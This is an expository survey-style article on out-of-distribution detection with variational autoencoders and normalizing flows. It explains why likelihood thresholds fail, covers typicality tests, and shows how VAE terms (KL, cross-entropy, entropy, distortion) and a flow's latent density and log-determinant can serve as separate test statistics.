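# Model-specific test statistics for out-of-distribution detection in variational autoencoders and normalizing flows

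## Why split a likelihood into parts to detect unfamiliar inputs?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a machine-learning system's training data (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution). The task matters because a neural network returns an answer for any input, and on unfamiliar inputs the answer can be both confident and wrong. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel inputs as an important source of error for networks in routine use, and tested a measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow through pipelines.

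In the most demanding form of the task, a detector must classify one input at a time, without class labels for the training data or any examples of OOD inputs. There are practical reasons for accepting these restrictions. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, point out that labels for medical images such as tissue slides require experts and are often too expensive to get. Some methods classify whole batches, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are all familiar or all unfamiliar. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that a detector tuned to one kind of OOD input may be overconfident on another.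 However, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that training on a large and varied collection of outliers helps with kinds the model has never seen, though this requires access to such a collection.

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give in-distribution inputs more suspicious scores than OOD inputs. AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, without requiring a threshold or determining where to set one.

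An arrow points from the training dataset to the dataset used for OOD inputs. In CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the model learns from small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and the OOD inputs are photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

### Three kinds of generative model

A generative model learns a probability distribution p(x) over whole inputs, so it seems well suited to detecting unfamiliar ones. The value of p(x) at a particular input is the model's likelihood for it, nearly always expressed as a logarithm. For continuous data, the likelihood is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and this matters a good deal. Most of the experiments use models from three families.

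A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each input x using a latent variable z, typically a much shorter list of numbers that the model infers because the data do not contain it. The prior p(z) is the model's distribution over z before it receives an input. The decoder, a neural network, maps a value of z to a distribution over inputs. The encoder, a second network, maps x to a distribution q(z|x) over the latent values that might have produced it. This distribution is called the posterior, although it only approximates the true one. Computing the exact likelihood would require averaging the decoder's output over every possible z, which is not feasible, so training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds log p(x). The ELBO rises when the decoder assigns higher probability to x given latent values drawn from q(z|x), and falls as q(z|x) moves away from the prior.

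A normalizing flow computes the likelihood exactly, without such a bound. It uses an invertible function f, composed of many simple invertible layers, to map an input x to a latent z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image. The latent has a fixed base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The flow generates an image by drawing z from this distribution and applying the inverse of f. To compute an image's likelihood, it applies f, takes the density of z under the base distribution, and corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Kingma and Dhariwal introduced Glow in 2018, and it was the flow that most OOD studies used in the following years.

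An autoregressive model has no latent variable. It puts the pixels in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it, so that the likelihood is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

PixelCNN++, published in 2017, is the usual example for images. Its likelihood is also exact and takes a single pass through the network to compute. Generating an image is slow because the pixels have to be produced one at a time.

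### The failure of the likelihood threshold

The obvious way to turn any of these models into a detector is to set a threshold on the log-likelihood and flag inputs that fall below it. Morningstar and colleagues trace this one-sided rule to Bishop's 1994 paper, where it worked on 16-dimensional feature vectors. They suspect it worked partly because there were so few dimensions.

Flagging inputs with low likelihood as unfamiliar can fail completely on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more likely image. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images, which show house numbers, averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions the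 difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigns an SVHN image a density about 2 to the power 3,300 times higher, on average, than a held-out CIFAR-10 image. The averages are not due to a few outliers, because the whole SVHN histogram is shifted toward higher likelihoods. The same reversal occurred when Glow was trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and tested on MNIST's handwritten digits, and when it was trained on CelebA's celebrity faces and tested on SVHN. A VAE and a PixelCNN also showed it on the two dataset pairs they were tested on. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

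Hendrycks and colleagues reported the same surprising result for PixelCNN++ in the same year, with an AUROC of 0.158 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. Their other tests show that the likelihood still has some value as a score. The same model separated CIFAR-10 from Gaussian noise perfectly, and its average AUROC over eight kinds of OOD input was 0.658. The likelihood fails on certain kinds of input, and the user of a detector can't choose which kinds it will receive.

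Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 when using the likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect SVHN images. This means the model assigns a random SVHN house number a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 94% of the time. Flipping the sign of the score would fix this case but ruin the reverse one. For a Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the same score reached an AUROC of 0.990, which flipping would reduce to 0.010. Without OOD examples, nobody can tell beforehand which sign to use.

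The failure is easy to reproduce. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of about 0.063 with Glow, 0.064 with a hierarchical VAE (one with several layers of latent variables) and 0.155 with PixelCNN++. Glow and PixelCNN++ compute the likelihood exactly, so the looseness of the VAE's bound cannot be the main cause. In 2025 Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. For flows, Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the failure to a reliance on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which familiar and unfamiliar images share.

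### High density is not the same as typical

The reasoning behind the threshold is also faulty, and would be even if the model were perfect. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) argued in *WAIC, but Why?* that even an exactly computed likelihood may not be enough to score OOD inputs, because the intuition that in-distribution inputs have the highest likelihoods is wrong in high dimensions.

A standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions shows why. Its log-density at a point x is

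$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2 - 50\log(2\pi),$$

which is greatest at the origin, where x is zero. Now draw a point at random. Its squared distance from the origin is a sum of 100 squared standard normal variables, each of which averages 1, so the sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The point therefore lies at a distance of about 10 from the origin, give or take 0.7. Its log-density is about 50 lower than the origin's, which makes the origin roughly 10²¹ times as dense as an ordinary draw. And still the chance that a draw lands even within distance 5 of the origin is less than one in ten trillion. The reason is volume. The space available at distance r grows in proportion to r⁹⁹, and near the origin there is so little of it that no density could make up for the lack. Density and volume balance in a thin shell, and that is where practically all the draws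 are. In d dimensions the shell has radius √d.

Something similar seems to happen with images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) recall that an all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tested on a model of FashionMNIST, although nobody had seen the model generate one. They proposed testing whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, a concept from Claude Shannon's information theory. The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its expected value, the entropy of the distribution. For the Gaussian, this set is the shell.

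The resulting typicality test, for a single input, computes

$$T(x)=\bigl|-\log p(x)-\hat H\,\bigr|,\qquad \hat H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log p(x_n),$$

where x₁ to x_N are the training inputs. It flags x when T(x) is large, whether the likelihood is too low or too high. In the Gaussian example the origin scores 50, while an ordinary draw rarely scores above 20. A held-out set of in-distribution inputs supplies the threshold: placed at the 99th percentile of their scores, it lets through all but about one familiar input in a hundred.

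In principle, the estimate Ĥ should be the model's entropy, which can be estimated from the model's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this and found it clearly worse than using the training data. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the sample-based version flagged none of the batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces, while the version based on training data flagged all of them. In practice, then, the test uses the model to measure how far a batch is from what is usual for the training data.

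The test was designed for batches, where averaging makes it stronger. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it detected 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image batches. It is weaker on single images, but still much better than thresholding the likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.064 for the likelihood. Bergamin and colleagues found nearly the same AUROC for Glow and their hierarchical VAE, but only about 0.65 for PixelCNN++. Because the test flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, it can do worse than the plain likelihood when OOD inputs really are less likely. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, the AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.914 for the plain likelihood.

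Choi and his co-authors considered typicality as an explanation for the original failure but did not think it was the crucial factor. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods to models that estimate the true distribution badly. They also prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without some assumption about which OOD inputs are relevant. The typicality test does not depend on which explanation is right, since an unusual likelihood is a reason for suspicion whether it comes from the geometry of high dimensions or a poor model. But the proof still applies to the test, which tacitly assumes that unfamiliar inputs will have unusual likelihoods, and sometimes they do not.

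### Equal totals, different parts

The clearest case is a model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA's celebrity faces, the log-likelihoods of the faces and of the CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value. The average for the whole CIFAR-10 set was even closer to the training average than the average for the held-out faces was. No threshold on T fixes this, and neither do larger batches. On single images, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.634 for the typicality test. The 2019 paper concluded that the likelihoods of deep generative models have a fundamental limitation.

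Morningstar and colleagues interpret the same result differently. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, the log-density of the latent and the correction for stretching, and the sum can look normal even when both terms are unusual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is near −4,000 for familiar images and the second near 10,000, each varying by a few hundred. The total is then about 6,000. An image with terms of −6,000 and 12,000 has the same total, so T does not flag it, though each term is far outside its usual range. When the group plotted the two terms of the CelebA model against each other, the CIFAR-10 images were noticeably displaced from the faces along the direction in which the total stays constant, so the displacement did not show in the total.

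A VAE's likelihood estimate also combines several terms, which describe how the posterior relates to the prior and how well the decoder reconstructs the input. Using model-specific terms, such as those of a flow or a VAE, makes a detector somewhat less general than the typicality test, which runs on any of the three families. But the detector can then check the typicality of each term separately, as Morningstar's density of states estimator (DoSE) does, and flag an input when one term is far from its usual value, even if the total is ordinary.

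## What do the KL, cross-entropy and entropy terms of a VAE measure?

For each input, Morningstar and colleagues compute five numbers, called statistics, from a trained VAE's posterior q(z|x), prior p(z) and decoder p(x|z).

The cross-entropy between posterior and prior is the average negative log-density that the prior assigns to latent values drawn from the posterior:

$$H[q(z|x),p(z)] = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(z)]$$

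It is large when the encoder places the input where the prior has little density, and small when the encoder places it near the prior's peak. The posterior entropy has the same form, with the posterior's own density in place of the prior's:

$$H[q(z|x)] = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log q(z|x)]$$

The entropy term measures how precisely the encoder locates the input in the latent space. Low entropy means that the posterior is concentrated in a small region, and high entropy means that it is spread over many latent values.

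Subtracting the entropy from the cross-entropy gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)] = H[q(z|x),p(z)] - H[q(z|x)]$$

The KL is never negative. It is zero only if the posterior and the prior are identical, in which case the latent code contains nothing specific to the input. The KL is also called the rate, a term from data compression. It is the average extra information needed to send latent values drawn from the posterior using a code designed for the prior instead of one designed for that posterior. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

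The fourth statistic is the expected log-likelihood under the decoder, E[log p(x|z)], again averaged over the posterior. It measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input from its code. Morningstar and colleagues call it the distortion, but that name usually refers to its negative, so that a higher distortion means a worse reconstruction. The fifth statistic is an estimate of log p(x).

### How the terms add up

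The ELBO, the training objective of a VAE, is a simple sum of these terms:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - H[q(z|x),p(z)] + H[q(z|x)]$$

The last two terms together are minus the KL. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, also gave the exact distance between the bound and the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathrm{KL}[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)]$$

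This is a different KL, which compares the encoder's posterior with the true posterior p(z|x) given by the prior and the decoder through Bayes' rule. We cannot compute this KL directly because the true posterior depends on the unknown p(x).

The gap has two sources, which *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured separately. Even the best Gaussian for a given input may not match the true posterior's shape (the approximation gap). And because one encoder handles all inputs, it seldom produces the best Gaussian for each one (the amortisation gap). The two were about equal on MNIST, but the amortisation gap was larger on FashionMNIST and much larger on CIFAR. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) also describes the amortisation gap as often the dominant one. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reports that an overfitted encoder can have a wider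 amortisation gap even on new inputs from the training distribution. The encoder is even less trustworthy on OOD inputs. A low ELBO may therefore reflect a poor approximate posterior, even if another latent value would have explained the input well.

The fifth statistic reduces this gap. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proposed drawing K latent values from the posterior, computing a weight for each, and taking the logarithm of the average weight:

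$$\log \hat p_K(x) = \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x|z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k|x)}$$

With K = 1, the expected value of this estimate is the ELBO. A larger K never lowers the expected value, which approaches log p(x) as K grows if the weights are bounded. Morningstar and colleagues use K = 16.

Because the averaging comes before the logarithm, the largest weights dominate the estimate. Suppose one of the 16 latent values has a log-weight 20 nats above all the others. The estimate lies about 2.8 nats below that log-weight, whereas the average of the 16 log-weights, which the ELBO would use, lies almost 19 nats below it. The estimate therefore depends on how much the weights vary, and the other four statistics do not determine it.

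### Formulas for a Gaussian posterior

In the standard VAE, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of J latent coordinates. The posterior is a Gaussian with independent coordinates, also known as a diagonal Gaussian, and the prior is a standard normal distribution. Kingma and Welling worked out the integrals for this case:

$$H[q(z|x),p(z)] = \frac{J}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2\right)$$

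$$H[q(z|x)] = \frac{J}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(1+\log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)] = \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right)$$

*KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) derives the last formula step by step, first for one coordinate and then for many. The decoder term averages the output of a neural network, so it has no such formula and requires sampling.

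The entropy measures only the width of the posterior, while the cross-entropy also depends on the means. When the posterior is narrow, σ² is close to zero and the cross-entropy measures little besides the squared distance of the code from the origin. The entropy can be negative because a narrow distribution has a density above 1. Both quantities depend on the scale of the latent coordinates, but this dependence cancels in the KL.

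A model with one latent coordinate shows what the KL loses by combining them. Take two inputs whose posteriors have the following means and standard deviations:

| Posterior | Cross-entropy (nats) | Entropy (nats) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, s.d. 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.88 | 1.81 |
| Mean 1.726, s.d. 0.5 | 2.53 | 0.73 | 1.81 |

For the input at mean 0, the cross-entropy is 0.919 + ½(0² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.92, barely above the lowest possible value, and the entropy is 1.419 + log 0.1 ≈ −0.88. Its code lies at the centre of the prior, so its KL comes entirely from its narrow posterior. The second input's posterior is five times as wide, which lowers the KL, but it lies well away from the centre, which raises the KL by the same amount. The KL alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two inputs, but if the training inputs all had posteriors with a standard deviation near 0.1, the second input's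 entropy of 0.73 would mark it as unusual.

The KL is still worth checking alongside the cross-entropy and entropy. A cross-entropy of 2.5 and an entropy of −0.9 might each be common in the training data, but never together in the same input. An input with both would have a KL of 2.5 − (−0.9) = 3.4, which could be far outside the usual range.

### Why an unfamiliar input can move a term either way

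The ELBO constrains the encoder and decoder only on training inputs, and they extrapolate on all others. Training therefore does not ensure that OOD inputs have the properties one might expect: codes far from the prior's centre, wide posteriors, a high KL and poor reconstructions.

Suppose that a VAE has 100 latent coordinates, that every posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, and that the codes of familiar inputs, taken together, follow the prior distribution exactly. The cross-entropies of familiar inputs then average about 142 nats, with a standard deviation of about 7, because of the same geometry that puts Gaussian draws in a thin shell. An OOD input that the encoder places at the origin has a cross-entropy of only 92 nats. Its KL is also low, at about 181 nats compared with an average of 230. A detector that flags only high values would rate this input as more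 familiar than nearly all of the training data.

*The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders* (Floto, Kremer and Nica, 2021) avoids this problem by changing the prior. The new prior is densest on a sphere around the origin. The latent part of the OOD score grows with the squared difference between the code's length and a preferred radius, so codes too close to the origin raise the score, as do codes too far from it. The paper also fixes the posterior's standard deviation at 1, which makes the posterior's entropy the same for every input and therefore useless for telling inputs apart.

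The entropy can also mislead, because a low value doesn't prove that an input is in-distribution. A wide posterior would make sense for an input that fits no particular latent value, but *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) warns that a single encoder may return confident but wrong posteriors for OOD inputs.

The decoder term does not have to get worse on OOD inputs either. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recounts earlier findings that VAEs can reconstruct OOD inputs perfectly. Even a bad reconstruction may have a score typical of in-distribution data. *WAIC, but Why?* reported that a VAE trained on FashionMNIST reconstructed clothes properly and left handwritten digits barely recognisable, yet the distortions of the two datasets were numerically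 similar. The distortion adds up errors over all the pixels and does not measure whether the digit is legible.

These changes can also offset one another. *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) sorts OOD inputs into four cases, according to whether their latent codes overlap with those of in-distribution data and whether the decoder reconstructs them well. A poorly reconstructed input can still have an ordinary ELBO if the prior density at its code is unusually high. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, SVHN as the OOD dataset and 100 latent dimensions, the norm of the latent code and the reconstruction error each separated the datasets more clearly than the ELBO did. An input with an ordinary code and a good reconstruction is difficult to detect because neither measurement distinguishes it from in-distribution data.

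A detector therefore has to treat unusually high and unusually low values of each statistic as suspicious, as the typicality test does for the total.

### From classifiers to VAEs

The use of the KL as a warning sign began with a one-sided rule, in which a high value counted as suspicious. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, applied it to a classifier. The variational information bottleneck resembles a VAE, but its decoder predicts the label y and does not rebuild the input. Training maximises

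$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y|z) - \beta\log\frac{q(z|x)}{m(z)}\right],$$

where β sets the price of the information in the code, and m(z), known as the marginal, plays the part of the prior. The marginal is learned, so it comes to approximate the density of the training images' codes. It does so in a small space, which had three dimensions in the main experiment. A high KL from m(z) means that the encoder has put an image where training images are rare, or has located it with unusual precision.

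When this classifier was trained on FashionMNIST, the KL detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.832 for the entropy of the predicted labels, a more familiar measure of uncertainty. The KL also did better on random noise (0.976 against 0.908) and upside-down clothes (0.897 against 0.864). Both did poorly on mirror-image clothes (0.687 for the KL and 0.657 for label entropy). However, label entropy was better at detecting the classifier's mistakes on ordinary test images, with an AUROC of 0.912 against 0.847 for the KL.

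That reversal makes sense if the KL is high for unusual inputs and the label entropy is high for ambiguous ones. One handbag with a very long handle had a high KL although the classifier was certain of its label. For other images, the KL was low but the classifier split its prediction between two classes. Images from the training distribution can also have a high KL. In a version with a two-dimensional latent space, only five of the ten images with the highest KL were upside-down clothes. Of the others, two each showed two pairs of trousers, which is rare in the dataset, and two were unusual coats.

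Choi, Jang and Alemi then dropped the labels and took the KL from an ordinary VAE. In *WAIC, but Why?*, the KL reached an AUROC of 0.871 on FashionMNIST → MNIST, compared with 0.423 for the 16-sample estimate of the log-likelihood. Distortion made up most of the likelihood estimate and was similar for clothes and digits, so it masked the difference in the KL. Retraining with the KL's weight in the training objective cut to a tenth made the likelihood useful on this task, so the choice of weight affects which statistic detects the outliers.

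The KL also detected every input that the group had deliberately altered to raise its estimated likelihood, although the likelihood ranked essentially all of these inputs as more familiar than real test images. The alterations had mainly lowered the distortion, which was the larger term. On subtler changes, the KL could do worse than the likelihood. With a VAE trained on MNIST, the KL had an AUROC of 0.618 for upside-down digits, compared with 0.800 for the likelihood, and 0.600 compared with 0.841 for mirror-image digits. Neither statistic is better on every kind of input, which is a reason to use both in a detector.

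### Learned priors and sampled estimates

The VAEs that Morningstar and colleagues trained have a two-dimensional latent space and a learned prior, a mixture of 200 Gaussians with adjustable weights, means and covariances:

$$p(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{200}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;m_k,S_k)$$

The cross-entropy no longer has a closed form, because computing it would require averaging the logarithm of a 200-term sum. The KL contains the cross-entropy, so it has no closed form either. The formula for the posterior entropy still applies because it does not depend on the prior. *eXact-Prior Variational Autoencoder (X-VAE)* (2026), which also uses a Gaussian mixture prior, trains with a computable bound in place of the exact KL.

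A learned prior also changes what the statistics mean. A high cross-entropy means that a code is far from the origin if the prior is a standard normal, but far from the training codes if the prior is learned. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) make this precise in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, using the known result that the average of the training posteriors has a smaller mean KL from them than any other distribution. A learned prior approximates this average, so an input's KL measures its distance from a kind of centre of the training data. They argue that one distribution is usually too coarse to represent complex data, and their own method learns several centres and scores an input by its expected distance from them. A mixture of 200 Gaussians should be less coarse than a single Gaussian because it can have a separate peak for each cluster of codes.

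To compute the statistics without closed forms, Morningstar and colleagues average over 16 latent values drawn from the posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[f(z)]\approx\frac{1}{16}\sum_{t=1}^{16}f(z_t)$$

The function f(z) is −log p(z) for the cross-entropy and log p(x|z) for the decoder term. Ordinary random draws would give the same image a slightly different score each time, so the group derives the random number generator's seed from a hash of the image and the sample number t. A hash function always turns the same data into the same number, but that number is otherwise practically unpredictable. Each image therefore gets the same 16 draws on every run, and the draws for different images are effectively independent.

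Fixing the seed makes the sampling error repeatable but doesn't reduce it. In the one-dimensional example, the true cross-entropy for the posterior with mean 1.726 is 2.53 nats, and a 16-sample estimate has a standard error of about 0.22 nats. For the narrow posterior at the origin, the standard error is below 0.01 nats.

In an appendix, Morningstar and colleagues plot histograms of all five statistics for in-distribution test images and several kinds of OOD input. For the VAE trained on MNIST, the estimated log-likelihood already separates OOD inputs well. For the one trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihoods of clothes often overlap strongly with those of OOD inputs, and the KL appears much more informative. This agrees with the earlier result of Choi and his co-authors on the same training data, although the likelihood's AUROC for MNIST digits rose from 0.423 in their work to 0.931 here.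 The earlier model's decoder used a Bernoulli distribution for each pixel, which Morningstar and colleagues replaced because it captures variation among mid-grey values poorly. The models also differed in their priors and training, so the decoder may not account for the whole increase, but the likelihood's performance clearly depends on how the VAE was built.

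## What do the latent density and log-determinant of a flow measure?

A normalizing flow maps an input x to a latent code z = f(x), and its log-likelihood is the sum of two numbers:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The latent log-density is the log-density of the code z under the base distribution. For a standard Gaussian base in d dimensions, it equals −½‖z‖² − (d/2) log 2π, so it depends only on the norm of z. In the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image, the log-density of random draws from the base averages −4,359 nats, with a standard deviation of 39.

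The second number, the log-determinant, is the log of the factor by which f stretches a tiny volume around x. This factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian ∂f/∂x, the matrix of derivatives of every latent coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. Stretching raises the likelihood because the volume then covers more of the latent space and contains more of the base distribution's probability. For example, a one-dimensional flow f(x) = 3x with a standard Gaussian base describes data with a standard deviation of 1/3. The density of x at zero is three times the base density there, and the log-determinant is the difference between their logs, log 3 ≈ 1.10 nats.

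Two flows with the same p(x) can divide log p(x) differently between the log latent density and the log-determinant, so either term is informative only when compared with its values on the same flow's training data.

### The layers of a Glow step

A flow is a chain of layers, and its log-determinant is the sum of the layers' log-determinants (in continuous-time flows, an integral replaces the sum). The flow in *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) repeats a step made of three layers. In the table, h, w and c are the height, width and number of channels of the layer's input.

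| Layer | Operation | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Activation normalisation | Multiplies each channel by a learned scale s and adds a learned shift | h·w·Σ log\|s\| |
| Invertible 1×1 convolution | Multiplies the c channel values at each position by a learned matrix W | h·w·log\|det W\| |
| Affine coupling | Scales and shifts half of the channels by amounts computed from the other half | Σ log\|s(x_b)\| |

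The coupling layer splits its input into halves x_a and x_b. A neural network reads x_b and returns a scale s and a shift t for every value in x_a, and the layer outputs

$$y_a = s(x_b)\odot x_a + t(x_b),\qquad y_b = x_b,$$

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. Because x_b passes through unchanged, the inverse can recompute s and t and undo the operation. The determinant is cheap to compute as well. Since y_b does not depend on x_a, the Jacobian is triangular and its determinant is simply the product of the scales, however complicated the network is.

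After training, the parameters of the first two layers are the same for every input, so these layers add the same amount to every input's log-likelihood. For example, if activation normalisation multiplied every channel of a 32 by 32 colour image by 1.1, it would add 3,072 × log 1.1 ≈ 293 nats. Differences in the log-determinant between inputs therefore come entirely from the scales in the coupling layers.

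Some flows have no such scales. The coupling layers of NICE, a flow from 2014, only shift their inputs, so its log-determinant is the same for every input. The log-determinant is therefore useless as a test statistic, and the likelihood and latent density rank all inputs identically.

The sign of the log-determinant can depend on a programming choice. Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the published Glow code passes the scales through a sigmoid function, which keeps them below 1, so the coupling layers can only shrink volumes and their log-determinants are never positive. An exponential function, the other common choice, allows scales above 1 and therefore positive log-determinants. With the sigmoid, the model still assigned high likelihoods to unfamiliar images.

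### Why low-variance images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the latent density and log-determinant separately for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN images had slightly lower latent densities than CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their log-determinants were clearly higher, by enough to give SVHN the higher likelihood overall.

This made the volume term look responsible. Maximising it encourages sensitivity to small changes in the input, whereas many established training methods penalise that sensitivity. To test this, the group trained a constant-volume Glow, which keeps the 1×1 convolutions but has coupling layers that shift values without scaling them. SVHN still got a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. The volume term is the same for every input in this model, so the whole gap must come from the latent density, which is now higher for SVHN. An OOD dataset can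 therefore have higher latent densities than the training data in one version of an architecture and lower ones in another.

The constant-volume model is simple enough for an approximate analysis. Let p* be the training distribution and q the OOD distribution, and suppose that both have the same mean image x₀. Near x₀, a quadratic function approximates the model's log-likelihood. When this function is averaged over each distribution and the averages are subtracted, the constant terms cancel and the linear terms vanish, leaving

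$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}.$$

The gap thus depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood and on the difference between the covariance matrices Σ. A constant log-determinant has no curvature, and a Gaussian log-density curves downward, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher average likelihood. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, with variances summed over all pixel positions in each colour channel, the gap is

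$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of the base distribution and the α's depend on the convolution weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts the reversal for any weights.

The paper describes this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, and a simpler case shows the size of the effect. If a model is a standard Gaussian and the OOD data have the same centre but half the standard deviation, their average log-density is higher than that of in-distribution data by ½(1 − ¼) = 0.375 nats per coordinate, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 coordinates.

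The approximation is crude because it ignores correlations between pixels and the way each shift varies with the other half of the image. The two mean images are also only roughly equal. Its predictions still matched the results for ordinary Glow models. ImageNet has a higher variance than CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and a Glow trained on ImageNet gave all three higher likelihoods than ImageNet's own test images. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A uniform grey image, the extreme case, scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, compared with 3.464 for real test images. However, an ordinary Glow's log-determinant has its own curvature, so the formula does not guarantee the reversal for these models.

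Changing the contrast of out-of-distribution images can also hide them from detection. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, doubled the contrast of SVHN images, which lowered their likelihoods so that the distribution of likelihoods coincided with CIFAR-10's. Neither a likelihood threshold nor the typicality test can then separate the two datasets, and the manipulation requires no knowledge of the model's parameters.

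### Coupling layers as forecasts

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers directly and found that they learn to predict pixels from other pixels, which variance alone doesn't explain.

The training objective encourages this. A large scale s raises the log-determinant, but it also tends to lengthen the latent code, which lowers the latent density. The layer can avoid the penalty if its shift nearly cancels the pixel value before scaling. Writing m = −t/s, the coupling operation becomes y = s(x − m). If y went straight to a standard Gaussian base, one pixel would contribute

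$$\log s-\tfrac12 s^2(x-m)^2-\tfrac12\log 2\pi,$$

which is the log-density of x under a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation 1/s. So m acts as a forecast of the pixel, and 1/s as the expected error. On this reading the log-determinant measures how precise the network expects its forecasts to be, and the latent density measures how large the errors are relative to that expectation. Real flows have many more layers, so this is only approximate.

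In an invented example, the expected error is 0.1 in a textured photograph and 0.01 in the smooth background of a house number. The log-determinant per pixel is then log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats for the textured image and log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats for the smooth one. If the typical error in the smooth image is actually 0.012, its latent term falls by only about 0.22 nats, so the smooth image still scores about 2.1 nats higher per pixel. Glow showed this pattern on SVHN, with a slightly lower latent density and a much higher log-determinant. In a constant-volume flow the scales cannot adapt, so small errors produce latent codes with small norms, and the smooth image's advantage appears in the latent density.

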